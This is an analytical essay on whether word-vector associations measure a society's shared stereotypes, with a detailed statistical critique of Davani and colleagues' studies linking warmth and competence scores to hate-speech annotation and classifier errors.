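The overall average was 0.57, and 24 of the 28 results were in the expected direction. Old books for adults supply most of the words, but all seven corpora had similar weight in the average. The telephone conversations are particularly useful evidence because they come from 543 ordinary adults rather than professional writers or heavy internet users. They also had the largest effect.

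The results are less uniform than the researchers suggest in a post for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, where they call the results "undeniable evidence" that gender stereotypes are collective. Only eight of the 28 tests had a p-value below 0.05. Charlesworth and colleagues found little significant variation between corpora, but each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so a difference between two corpora would have to be almost 0.6, as large as the average effect, to be significant. The first two corpora are also not independent confirmations, because they come from the same conversations, and a child whose mother talks about the kitchen will probably talk about it too.

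Charlesworth and colleagues also scored 170 personality traits and found that 72 per cent leaned towards one gender by more than 0.1. Most of these associations were not individually significant, and noise could produce many of them. If no trait had a real association and every score had a standard error of 0.2, about 62 per cent would still exceed 0.1 in either direction. The scores' agreement with people's judgments is more convincing. For 23 of the traits, the scores correlated at 0.72 with the share of adults in a 1975 study who considered the trait masculine or feminine, although with so few traits the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

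### Collective concepts

In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) use the term "collective concept" for what a community's combined writing reveals about an idea. Using vectors trained on 630 billion words from the web, mostly in English, they found that words such as *person* and *humanity* were closer to words for men than to words for women. The same was true of 538 common trait words, although the difference was smaller.

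Bailey and colleagues' results also differ from questionnaire results. In surveys, people usually describe men as more brave than compassionate and women as the reverse. In the vectors, words for women were closer to stereotypically female traits than to male ones, but words for men were about equally close to both. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that if men are the default humans, words for men will occur near every kind of human trait.

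WEAT cannot detect this asymmetry. Suppose words for men have a cosine of 0.20 with both *brave* and *compassionate*, while words for women have cosines of 0.16 and 0.18. Before WEAT divides by the standard deviation, its score is

(0.20 − 0.20) − (0.16 − 0.18) = 0.02

If the cosines were 0.20 and 0.19 for men and 0.17 and 0.18 for women, each gender would be closer to its own stereotype than to the other's by 0.01, but the score would still be 0.02.

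Bailey and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from surveys. Questionnaires ask people to compare men with women, which may encourage them to give each gender opposite traits. Alternatively, stereotypes and collective concepts may differ. On this view, a stereotype is an individual's belief, while a collective concept also includes ideas from traditions and institutions and is more than the sum of what people believe.

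The second explanation supports the idea that vectors measure something collective, but it makes them a worse substitute for a survey, because even perfect vectors could disagree with what people believe. Bailey and colleagues point out that if everyone stopped equating people with men tomorrow, the bias would survive in AI systems built on older text. Few people would still call that bias a society's shared stereotype if nobody held it.

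### Agreement and transmission

Another defence of the argument treats culture as consensus, so that a belief belongs to a culture if its members agree on it. To measure consensus, a researcher can ask many people the same questions separately and check how closely their answers match. Averaging the answers then cancels out personal quirks and leaves what people have in common. A word vector is also an average, but nobody can check how far the writers agreed. The nearest equivalent is to compare corpora, as Charlesworth and colleagues did, though this gives only seven sources.

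Language may also pass stereotypes on. Charlesworth and colleagues give the example of telling a child to "get mommy from the kitchen", which describes where one mother is but can also teach the child where mothers belong. *What Might Books Be Teaching Young Children About Gender?* covers 247 popular, contemporary children's books, many of which associate girls with reading and boys with maths. Bailey and colleagues argue that children notice statistical patterns in language and could learn from them how others think of men and women, even if nobody tells them. Consistent with this, Lewis and Lupyan found that speakers of languages with stronger gender associations in text tend to have stronger gender associations themselves.

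If language teaches stereotypes, the associations in text matter even when the writers do not believe them. But text then measures what people are exposed to, and people do not accept everything they read.

### Whose words a corpus contains

Davani and colleagues support their claim about normative stereotypes by citing Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Bender and colleagues agree that language models learn stereotypes from text, but they argue that web text mainly contains the "hegemonic" view, that of dominant groups. They warn against treating such text as representative of humanity.

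They explain that the selection happens partly because young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Harassment drives some groups away from popular sites, and web crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where those groups write instead. Older people, for example, discuss age discrimination in blogs that few other sites link to. Women and girls make up only 8.8 to 15 per cent of contributors to Wikipedia, the source of Davani and colleagues' vectors.

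Developers then filter the text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, when 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, it filtered a much larger web crawl by keeping the pages most similar to GPT-2's training data. Another large dataset excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words are about sex, so the filter also removes pages that LGBTQ people wrote for their own communities.

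Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in training text than in the population. They infer this from who writes the text and how developers select it, rather than by comparing the text with a survey. The Reddit figures are also indirect, because they describe the people who chose the pages, who may have been quite different from the people who wrote them. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat web text as a sample of a population.

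A simple calculation shows why a larger corpus does not solve the problem. Suppose men associate women with the home at a strength of 0.6 on some scale, and women do so at 0.2. If there are equally many men and women, the average for society is 0.4. If men write 85 per cent of the text, the average in the text is

0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.54

Ten times as much text from the same mix of writers would still give 0.54. Survey researchers can correct for having too few women by giving the women's answers more weight, but a web corpus usually lacks information about who wrote each text.

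Bailey and colleagues considered whether men's writing could explain their result. They repeated the analysis with biomedical text, where they expected an even larger share of male authors, and found about the same bias. If men alone were responsible, the bias should have been larger. But biomedical text differs from other web text in many ways besides its authors' gender. A better test, which Bailey and colleagues suggest, would be to train separate vectors on text by men and by women.

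### What repetition can mean

A frequent association in a corpus does not show that many people share it, even if the set of writers is balanced, because writers who produce more text have more influence on training. Suppose 5,000 people each write one sentence about a group, and one news agency publishes 10,000. The agency supplies two-thirds of the group's contexts, so its house style can look like the opinion of thousands. In a 2019 version of the web collection that Bailey and colleagues used, the websites with the most text included sites for patents, news and scientific papers. A few documents can also have a large effect. Brunet and colleagues reversed a gender score by removing less than 0.1% of a newspaper's articles.

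Pooling text can even create an association that none of the writers makes. Words that appear near the same words get similar vectors, so *grandmothers* and *kind* can move closer together if some writers use *smiled* about grandmothers and others use it about kind people.

Repetition can also reflect facts. About 75 per cent of men worldwide are in the labour force, compared with 52 per cent of women, so people who accurately describe their own families will associate work with men more often than with women. "Daddy is still at the office" may simply describe one father. Charlesworth and colleagues found that the gender scores of 82 occupations correlated at 0.53 with the share of men in each. The correlation was 0.46 even in the speech of young children.

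Finding the same association in several corpora does not show that it is a stereotype rather than a fact, because a widely known fact should also appear in all of them. Garg and colleagues found better evidence by showing that the scores for occupations match people's stereotypes in ways that employment statistics do not explain. Similar evidence is harder to get for warmth, since no official statistics record how kind the members of each group are.

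### Mixed decades and mixed societies

A shared stereotype belongs to a particular society at a particular time, but a corpus may combine texts from several societies and periods. Charlesworth and colleagues used books that were mostly about a century old, reasoning that people still read them. In their four main tests, stereotypes were weaker in the newer films and television programmes than in the books, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). It could reflect social change or differences between books and scripts.

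If an association falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over a century and a corpus contains equal amounts of text from the beginning and the end, the average is 0.5, which is wrong for both. This matters less for web crawls, because most pages are a year or two old when the crawler collects them. But new pages can repeat old text, and a model keeps its training data's associations until someone retrains it. The dialect judgments that resembled a 1933 survey more than recent surveys may be an example.

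Text about the past can change too. Bender and colleagues describe how Wikipedia editors responded to the growth of the Black Lives Matter movement by writing more articles about shootings of Black people, including earlier cases. Movements that get little press coverage have no such effect, and news outlets often ignore peaceful protests in favour of violent ones. Text can therefore miss or misrepresent a change in attitudes.

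A corpus is also defined by language rather than by country. The scripts that Charlesworth and colleagues collected include both the British *Doctor Who* and the American *Breaking Bad*. Bailey and colleagues' term "linguistic community" is more accurate than the name of a country, but the people who write English online do not form a single society with one set of norms.

### What survives in the vectors

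Vectors preserve much of what recurs in language, including many gender associations, but they also reflect the setting in which people speak. In the parents' speech, Charlesworth and colleagues found almost no association of women with home and men with work (−0.13). They suggest that this is because the recordings are mostly of mothers talking about daily life at home, where sentences such as "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon" are common. If so, the low score reflects the setting of the recordings and does not show that the parents were free of the stereotype.

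Conversely, a topic can create a recurring association in the vectors that does not reflect what people believe or mean. Van Loon and colleagues found that apparent regional prejudice in vectors from Twitter mostly followed how often people mentioned Black names.

### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

Even if a corpus represents a society, and the vectors trained on it contain a real association between old people and incompetence, the writers may all know the stereotype without believing it, like the less prejudiced students in Devine's experiment.

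Devine argues that a stereotype comes to mind automatically when people encounter a member of the group, and that less prejudiced people then suppress it. Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticise the evidence that this automatic activation happens in everyone. Even if Devine is wrong about that, people could still know a stereotype that they reject.

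Text that argues against a stereotype can strengthen it in the vectors, so a more representative corpus may give a more misleading score. For example, adding blogs in which older people discuss age discrimination could move *old* closer to *incompetent*.

Researchers have had a similar debate about the Implicit Association Test. In *Conceptualizing Personal and Extrapersonal Associations*, Olson, Fazio and Han define extrapersonal associations as information in a person's memory that does not contribute to their own attitude. For example, someone who loves peanuts may know that they are dangerous to people with allergies. In *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, Olson and Fazio (2004) argue that such associations distort the standard test, and they developed a "personalised" version to reduce the problem. Their results are consistent with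 the idea that society's negative portrayal of minorities affects the standard test.

In *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test increases explicit evaluation of target concepts*, Nosek and Hansen doubt that the personalized version is a purer measure. In studies covering 58 topics, they found signs that it encourages people to judge directly whether they like something, which makes it more like a questionnaire. Results from the two versions could therefore differ even if extrapersonal associations affected neither.

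This debate affects how to interpret the match between WEAT and the Implicit Association Test. If the standard test partly measures what a culture portrays, vectors could match it without containing anyone's personal beliefs. Bhatia and Walasek's results weakly support this interpretation, since their vectors best matched questionnaire answers about the culture's attitudes.

### Bias as a property of situations

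Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) argue instead, in *The Bias of Crowds*, that the averages describe places more than people. People show bias on implicit tests on average, but an individual's score can change a lot within weeks. To explain this, they argue that the tests measure how easily an association comes to mind, which depends on a person's surroundings as well as the person. For example, negative associations with Black people might come to mind more often for students who walk past a Confederate monument every day.

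*Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) describes data from students on 18 campuses who took a test twice. Individual students' two scores correlated at only 0.25, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72. When the researchers randomly reassigned students to campuses in the data, the correlation between averages fell to about the individual level. Some campuses therefore had consistently higher bias than others.

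Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, object that implicit bias is more likely to be an individual trait that the test measures with a lot of error. If people with stronger biases are concentrated on some campuses, averaging will cancel the errors and produce the same stable differences. They also calculated averages for each day of the week. The day accounted for only about 0.01 per cent of the variation in individual scores, but the daily averages were very stable, with a correlation of 0.95. They considered it absurd to conclude that bias is mainly a property of weekdays.

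Payne and colleagues agree about the statistics but reply that even a small weekday effect could matter across a whole country. They also point to evidence that the averages are informative about places, such as the finding that average bias in US counties is related to the share of the population that was enslaved in 1860. The disagreement continues, and in May 2026 EASP's *Call for submissions to special issue* invited papers for a journal issue on ten years of the model.

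As the weekday example shows, a tiny influence can become very stable in a large enough average. An association in word vectors that stays the same across billions of words therefore need not reflect a strong or common belief. Payne and colleagues also stress that averaging removes random error but not systematic error, such as having too few women among the writers.

Their model suggests a more modest interpretation of vectors, as a description of the associations people encounter. However, a campus has a known population, whereas nobody reads the whole web and different people read different parts of it. A better analogy would be to train vectors on what a particular community reads and compare them with test results from the same community.

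### Four meanings of "normative"

Researchers could call an association normative because it is widespread in text, widely known, widely believed or enforced. Suppose 90 per cent of a population know the stereotype that old people are incompetent, 25 per cent believe it, and hardly anyone thinks old people *should* be incompetent. The same vector score is compatible with all three figures.

Vectors are the most direct evidence that an association is widespread in text, as long as the association does not come from word frequency, an unusual topic or a few documents. The evidence is good for gender in English, because similar associations appear in books, telephone calls and web pages. But Charlesworth et al. and Bailey et al. tested only gender, so their results do not show whether associations with immigrants, Muslims or disabled people are equally consistent across kinds of text.

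If a stereotype is common in the text people read, we can reasonably infer that they know it, although this depends on who reads what. A stereotype that is rare in text may still be widely known, because people may know it so well that they rarely write it down. Asking people how others view a group tests directly whether they know its stereotype, and Fiske and colleagues did this by collecting ratings from society's perspective.

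A vector does not show how many writers agree with a stereotype, so evidence that the stereotype is widely believed has to come from another source. Vector scores could still help predict beliefs if they closely matched survey averages of people's own views across many groups, but the survey would be the evidence for using them this way.

Vectors are least informative about whether a society enforces a stereotype. "Women are gentle" and "women should be gentle" both put *women* near *gentle*, and the vectors do not record that only the second is a demand. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people may use language to teach children who should hold which roles. They note that the association of women with home and men with work was the strongest of the four they tested, although the differences between the four were not significant. They also give a simpler explanation, that children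 can easily see who goes out to work. Evidence of enforcement would have to come from how people treat those who go against the stereotype, such as a woman who is blunt at work or a father who stays at home.

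## A case: explaining hate-speech labels with stereotype scores

Davani and colleagues tested whether stereotypes about a group affect the detection of hate speech. They used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social media site Gab. Eighteen trained annotators had labelled the posts as hateful or not, with at least three labelling each post. Developers use labels like these to train classifiers, programs that sort new posts automatically. Study 1 measured stereotypes with a questionnaire, while Studies 2 and 3 used word vectors.

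### Study 1: people's own ratings

Davani and colleagues recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed a check with three test posts. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups on scales from 1 to 8. Warmth was the average of the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and competence was the rating for intelligence. Participants then decided which of 56 posts, seven about each group, were hate speech. The researchers chose these posts because the original annotators had disagreed about them.

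Participants who rated a group as more competent labelled more posts about it as hateful, by 3 per cent for each point on the scale. The effect is small, since even a rating of 8 rather than 1 corresponds to only about 23 per cent more labels. Warmth had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues suggest that untrained annotators protect groups they consider competent and tend to ignore attacks on the others.

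It is less clear that competence in particular matters. The average warmth and competence ratings of the eight groups correlate at 0.91. If individual participants' ratings correlate as strongly, a regression that includes both can hardly separate their effects. The posts also don't always match the group that participants rated. Three of the seven posts about women attack feminism, and someone can think highly of women's intelligence without seeing criticism of feminism as hate speech.

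Participants also disagreed less with one another about posts on groups they considered competent. However, the formula that Davani and colleagues give for disagreement counts the people who chose the *same* label. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but if they used the formula as printed, participants disagreed more about these posts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), included an Implicit Association Test analysis that the published paper leaves out. Participants with more implicit bias against a group labelled more posts about it as hateful, as did participants who rated the group more favourably. One possible explanation is that the test partly measures awareness of how badly others treat a group.

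### Study 2: scores for group names

Study 2 used the original annotators' labels. Davani and colleagues had no stereotype ratings from these annotators, so they used GloVe and their two dictionaries to score 63 group terms on warmth and competence. The analysis covered 5,535 posts with 7,550 mentions of these terms. The table shows the regression coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Warmth score | Competence score |
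|---|---|---|
| Annotators disagree about the post | −2.62 (0.76) | −5.27 (0.62) |
| Majority labels the post as hateful | −3.74 (4.05) | −7.77 (3.47) |

Annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with higher scores. They also labelled fewer posts as hateful when the group had a higher competence score, the opposite of the result in Study 1. The effect of warmth on hate labels was not significant.

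The coefficients look large because they describe an increase of 1 in cosine similarity. The competence scores ranged only from −0.03 to 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.04. For an increase of one standard deviation, the odds of a hate label change by a factor of

exp(−7.77 × 0.04) ≈ 0.73

which is a fall of 27 per cent. The standard error leaves a wide range of plausible values, from about 4 to 44 per cent.

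The true uncertainty is probably greater. The regression allows for several mentions in the same post, but there are only 63 different competence scores. *White* alone accounts for about a tenth of the mentions, judging by the counts in Study 3. If posts about white people are unusual for some reason unrelated to competence, that word can shift the result considerably. The effect on hate labels has a reported p-value of 0.025, so it might not be significant in a model that also allowed for differences between group terms.

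The result for disagreement may partly follow from the result for hate labels. In their preprint, Davani and colleagues report an average disagreement of 0.50 for hateful posts and 0.13 for other posts, where 0 means that all annotators agree. Suppose 30 per cent of posts about one group are hateful and 10 per cent of posts about another. With these averages, the expected disagreement is

first group: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.13 ≈ 0.24

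second group: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 0.17

Annotators disagree more about posts on the first group even though its reputation doesn't affect how they judge a given post. Comparing disagreement separately for hateful and non-hateful posts would show whether competence has any further effect.

Davani and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for how often each group appears in the Gab posts. This control does not rule out the frequency error in word vectors, which depends on how common the words are in Wikipedia, the text the vectors were trained on.

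### Study 3: mistakes by classifiers

In Study 3, Davani and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the majority labels. Two started from the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and the third was a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that here used weighted word counts. They trained each one 100 times on a random 80 per cent of the posts and tested it on the rest. They then compared the classifiers' false positives (harmless posts labelled as hateful) and false negatives (hateful posts they missed) with the GloVe scores of the groups in the posts.

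| Type of mistake and score | BERT | RoBERTa | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, competence | −0.23* | −0.15* | −0.09* |
| False positives, warmth | −0.09* | −0.04* | −0.05* |
| False negatives, competence | −0.10* | 0.05* | −0.09* |
| False negatives, warmth | −0.04* | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Negative numbers mean fewer mistakes for groups with higher scores, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. All three classifiers produced more false positives for groups with low warmth and competence scores. The results for false negatives were inconsistent.

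The SVM does not use pre-trained vectors, so it can only have learned its pattern from the labelled posts. If a group's name appears in many hateful posts, a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of hate. This would produce false positives for frequently attacked groups even if every label were correct.

The false negatives are harder to interpret because Davani and colleagues divided their number by the number of all posts mentioning a group, not just the hateful ones. Suppose a classifier misses 30 per cent of hateful posts whichever group they mention. If 40 per cent of posts about one group are hateful and 20 per cent of posts about another, it misses 12 hateful posts per 100 posts about the first group and 6 per 100 about the second. The false positives don't have this problem, since a smaller share of the posts about a frequently attacked group are harmless, which leaves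 fewer that a classifier could wrongly label hateful.

The significance tests overstate the evidence because they count every prediction separately, even though each post appears in the test set about 20 times over the 100 runs. If the classifier always made the same prediction for a post, the standard errors should be √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large. With this correction, BERT's result for competence and false positives would still be clearly significant, but its result for warmth would be borderline. The rarest term, *non-binary*, had 13 predictions, probably all for a single post.

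### What "one point" means

Davani and colleagues report that a "one point increase" in competence goes with 20.3 per cent fewer false positives from BERT. The lowest- and highest-scoring groups are only 0.25 apart. If a point means 1 on the cosine scale, as it apparently does in Study 2, that difference would go with only about 6 per cent fewer false positives.

The standard errors suggest that they rescaled the scores for Study 3. In a model of this kind,

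standard error ≈ 1 / (standard deviation of the scores × √number of false positives)

One point in Study 3 is probably one standard deviation of the scores, or about 0.04 in cosine. The preprint gives a standard error of 0.01, which is too small for the cosine scale. The tests produced about 144,000 predictions for mentions of group terms, and even if every one were a false positive and half the scores were −0.03 and half 0.22, the standard error would be about 0.02. A standard error of 0.01 would fit scores with a standard deviation of 1 and about 10,000 false positives. On that scale, the lowest and highest groups would be about six points apart, which corresponds to about 76 per cent fewer false positives.

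An appendix table uses yet another scale, which maps cosines from −1 to 1 onto the questionnaire's range of 1 to 8. One point on that scale is a cosine difference of 0.29, which is more than the difference between the lowest and highest groups. A point on any of these scales is not equivalent to a point on the questionnaire in Study 1.

### The scores and the ratings disagree

The appendix table gives both the questionnaire ratings and the GloVe scores for the eight groups in Study 1.

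| Group | Competence: rating | Competence: GloVe | Warmth: rating | Warmth: GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 6.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Muslims | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Communists | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Liberals | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Black people | 7.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Gay people | 7.3 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Jewish people | 7.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Women | 7.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 |

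The ratings and the scores correlate at −0.07 for competence and 0.09 for warmth. Both figures come from the table's caption, which is unclearly worded, and Davani and colleagues do not discuss them in the main text. Jewish people had the highest competence rating but a slightly below-average GloVe score. Communists had by far the lowest ratings on both dimensions, but their GloVe scores were close to average.

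Eight groups are too few to show that the two measures are unrelated. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the competence correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.67, and the interval for warmth is similarly wide. Rounding also hides some of the small differences between the GloVe scores. But this is the study's only direct check of the scores against people's judgments, and it provides no support for using the scores in place of those judgments.

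The questionnaire was also an imperfect benchmark for a shared stereotype, because it asked for participants' own views. They gave every group except communists an average rating of at least 6.6 out of 8. They also rated Jews among the warmest groups, whereas Fiske and colleagues, who asked how society views each group, had found Jews in the competent but cold cluster. The GloVe scores might agree better with ratings of society's views, but Davani and colleagues did not collect any.

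They call the scores "normative" because, according to earlier research, "semantic representations encode socially embedded biases". This supports the general idea that vectors contain social associations, but not that these scores rank 63 groups as society does. In their preprint, they called the same scores "language-embedded" stereotypes. That name is more accurate because it does not imply that a society shares them.

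The paper also attributes the scores to language models, although they come from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. Davani and colleagues did not measure stereotypes in the BERT and RoBERTa models they trained as classifiers, so Study 3 compares those classifiers' mistakes with GloVe's associations. The study also has the one-pole problem, since a group can score high on both dictionaries simply because writers often discuss its members' character.

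### Why the effect of competence reversed

Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for why higher stereotyped competence went with more hate labels in Study 1 and fewer in Study 2. The first is that the annotators differed. Those in Study 2 were psychology students, mostly young and liberal, who had studied a coding manual and passed a test. Their training emphasised the harm hate speech does to marginalised groups, which may have made them more alert to attacks on groups that society considers incompetent.

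There is evidence that training and experience matter. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an earlier study in which amateurs labeled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both received training. But a general difference in strictness would not reverse the effect of competence. For that to happen, amateurs and experts would have to differ in how they respond to different groups.

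The second explanation is that the two studies used different posts. Study 1 used seven disputed posts for each group, while Study 2 used posts as they appeared on Gab, where users may attack groups with a poor reputation more often than other groups. If so, the annotators in Study 2 may have labelled the posts correctly, and the link between competence and hate labels would reflect whom Gab's users attack rather than a bias in the annotation.

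A third possibility is that the studies measured different things. Study 1 used personal ratings and Study 2 used GloVe scores, and the two hardly correlate for the eight groups they share. They also make different comparisons. The ratings in Study 1 varied more between people than between groups, so its result mostly shows whether people who think better of a group label more posts about it as hateful. Study 2 gives each group a single score and can only compare groups. Both results can be true at once, as in this invented example:

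| | People who rate the group lower | People who rate the group higher |
|---|---|---|
| Group with a poor reputation | rating 4, 50% labelled hateful | rating 6, 54% labelled hateful |
| Group with a good reputation | rating 6, 20% labelled hateful | rating 8, 24% labelled hateful |

For each group, people with a higher opinion of it label more posts as hateful. But the group with the better reputation gets fewer hate labels overall. The two studies could therefore disagree even if GloVe measured reputation perfectly.

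Three further experiments would help to decide between these explanations:

- Trained and untrained annotators could label the same posts. If competence had opposite effects in the two groups, training or background would be the likely cause.
- Annotators could judge identical sentences in which only the group's name changes. If the effect of competence disappeared, the posts would explain the result in Study 2.
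- A survey could ask how society views all 63 groups, and its ratings could replace the GloVe scores in Study 2. If the effect disappeared or changed direction, GloVe would be measuring something other than the surveyed stereotype.

Some of the necessary data already exist for other posts. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which includes individual annotators' ratings and self-reported race and adjusts for how severely each annotator rates. Adding the annotators' ratings of the groups would let researchers separate differences between annotators from differences between groups.

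Measuring bias directly instead of inferring it from disagreement would also help. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports cases where annotators often disagreed but did not, on average, over- or underestimate hate. More disagreement about a group therefore does not necessarily mean its majority labels are wrong.

### How later researchers used the idea

*Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) cites the preprint as evidence that warmth and competence in language can explain classifiers' biases, but does not test the preprint's scores. The researchers used pairs of opposites, such as *able* and *unable*, to remove these two dimensions from word vectors. They then ranked professions by their closeness to each of two groups. For race, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.69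 to 0.96 with their best method, but only to 0.74 with a simpler one. Using opposites avoids the one-pole problem, but the experiment does not show that the two dimensions match what people think of the groups.

Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) write in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection* that Davani and colleagues showed that classifiers learn normative stereotypes through their text representations. Study 3 does not establish this, because the stereotype scores came from GloVe and the SVM showed a similar pattern without word vectors. Vargas and colleagues test for bias without a stereotype score. They give a classifier pairs of sentences, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men, and treat different labels as a sign of bias.

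Other researchers measure the stereotype in the post instead of the group's reputation. In *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024), language models trained to predict stereotype scores gave hateful comments higher scores than other comments. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) used a language model to judge whether a sentence expresses warmth or coldness towards a group, and whether it presents the group as competent or incompetent. Classifiers were more accurate when these judgments were far from neutral. This may only be because strongly worded posts are easier to classify, and it does not show whether the group's reputation matters.

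Jin and colleagues also tested the effect of the group's name directly by inserting each of seven groups into 333 sentence templates. All five classifiers gave higher hatefulness scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims than to sentences about women and disabled people. The result for women fits the pattern in Study 3, because women have a higher GloVe competence score than gay people, Black people and Muslims. The result for disabled people does not fit the surveyed stereotype, because Fiske and colleagues' participants rated them as much less competent than women. With so few groups, competence is only one of many possible explanations for the differences.

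Newer models show a different pattern. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four large language models on 421 templates with the same seven groups. One model had a false-positive rate of 10.4 per cent for Black people, against at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. Most of these false positives came from slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which the test included only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared the groups on identical sentences, most of the differences in false positives disappeared. Similar differences in wording could have contributed to the false positives in Study 3, which used whatever posts mentioned each group.

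The remaining bias mainly concerned women. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models often explained the statements about women as personal dislike. If stereotypes of low competence led to missed hate speech, as the BERT result suggests, women should have been among the least affected groups. However, Wang and Song did not train their models on the Gab posts, so this tests the general idea rather than repeating Study 3.

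*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested whether bias in word vectors predicts bias in the software that uses them. According to *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), that study created English and Spanish vectors with different levels of bias. One of its tests compared how well a hate-speech detector worked on tweets about men and about women. In most cases, WEAT scores did not predict the software's bias. Study 3 compares many groups using one set of vectors, so this result does not contradict it, but it does mean that the link between vectors and classifier mistakes needs testing each time.

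In *Thesis Distillation*, Elsafoury (2023) examined a similar score, which measures how closely vectors associate marginalised groups with profanity. The score correlated positively with survey figures on how many people in each group experience online hate. The comparison covers only three groups (women, LGBTQ people and non-white ethnicities), so the correlation could easily be due to chance. Still, the survey measures something close to what the score is supposed to reflect. For warmth and competence, *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) provides human ratings of whole sentences. With these, researchers could check what posts say about a group before using the vector of its name.

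## Testing the scores against people and correcting for their errors

The eight groups that Davani and colleagues surveyed are too few to validate their GloVe scores. Li and colleagues propose a more thorough check, the Construct Validity Protocol, for any measure that uses text vectors to score a social concept. The researcher defines the concept, designs the score and then runs up to five kinds of test on the score. Li and colleagues have tried only two of these, both on their gratitude score, but all five could readily be adapted to warmth and competence.

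### Defining the target

The answer to "How competent do people consider immigrants?" depends on who is asked, when, and whether they report their own view or society's. A usable target would specify all three, such as the average answer that adults living in the United States in 2026 would give if asked how competent American society considers immigrants. This definition determines which survey could prove the score wrong. Without it, a researcher could compare the score with several surveys and report whichever agrees best.

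Under the protocol, the researcher also lists nuisance factors, which might affect the score but aren't part of the concept. For competence, these include how common a group's name is, what else the name can mean, the topics it appears with, and how favourably people view the group overall. The researcher also picks some clearly high, clearly low and borderline cases. Independent experts then examine how the score ranks these cases and judge which cues seem to produce the ranking.

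Researchers can reduce some nuisance factors when designing the score. Li and colleagues suggest *counterfactual neutralization*, which subtracts the score of a rewritten text that keeps the topic but leaves out the concept. With a large language model, a researcher could score the hidden state for *immigrants* in "The immigrants filled in the form" and subtract the score for *people* in "The people filled in the form". This would cancel much of what the sentence contributes, but not the topics that the model learned to associate with the word *immigrants* during training.

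### Stability

A score should not depend on arbitrary choices. A researcher measuring competence could combine two training methods, three lists of seed words and two names for each group, which gives twelve versions of every score. The researcher should first rescale each version to the same average and spread, because cosines from different vectors have different ranges.

To measure stability, Li and colleagues compared eight versions of their gratitude score that differed in the language model, the way of combining word vectors, and the treatment of punctuation and capitals. They used the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the versions give each item nearly the same score. The result was 0.85. They cite 0.75 as a common threshold for good agreement and 0.90 for excellent.

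A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation, in which each respondent had submitted a text and answered survey questions on the same subject. A large language model rated how much concern each text expressed about safety, rights and explainability. The ratings were highly consistent over five runs (intraclass correlations above 0.99), but their correlations with the respondents' survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

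Repeating the same prompt with the same model is an easy test of stability. The prompt also measured whether the text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. Stereotype scores can have the same problem if they measure how often writers discuss a group's competence rather than how competent they think the group is.

Researchers report stability much more often than agreement with people. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found rigorous evidence of reliability in 11, but only one showed that its measure agreed with an independent measure of the same concept.

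### Agreement with a survey

Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing, here the survey named in the definition. The researcher should choose the seed words, layer and formula using one set of groups and report the correlation for a different set. Otherwise, some of the agreement will come from picking the combination that happened to fit those groups best.

A correlation estimated from few groups is imprecise. If a score correlates with a survey at 0.6 across 40 groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.77. With 200 groups, it runs from about 0.50 to 0.68.

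Errors in the survey also limit the correlation. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, four to seven people rated what each sentence expressed about a person or group. When the researchers randomly split the raters in two, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Averages over all the raters are more reliable than averages over half of them. For competence, the standard correction gives a reliability of

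2 × 0.56 / (1 + 0.56) ≈ 0.72

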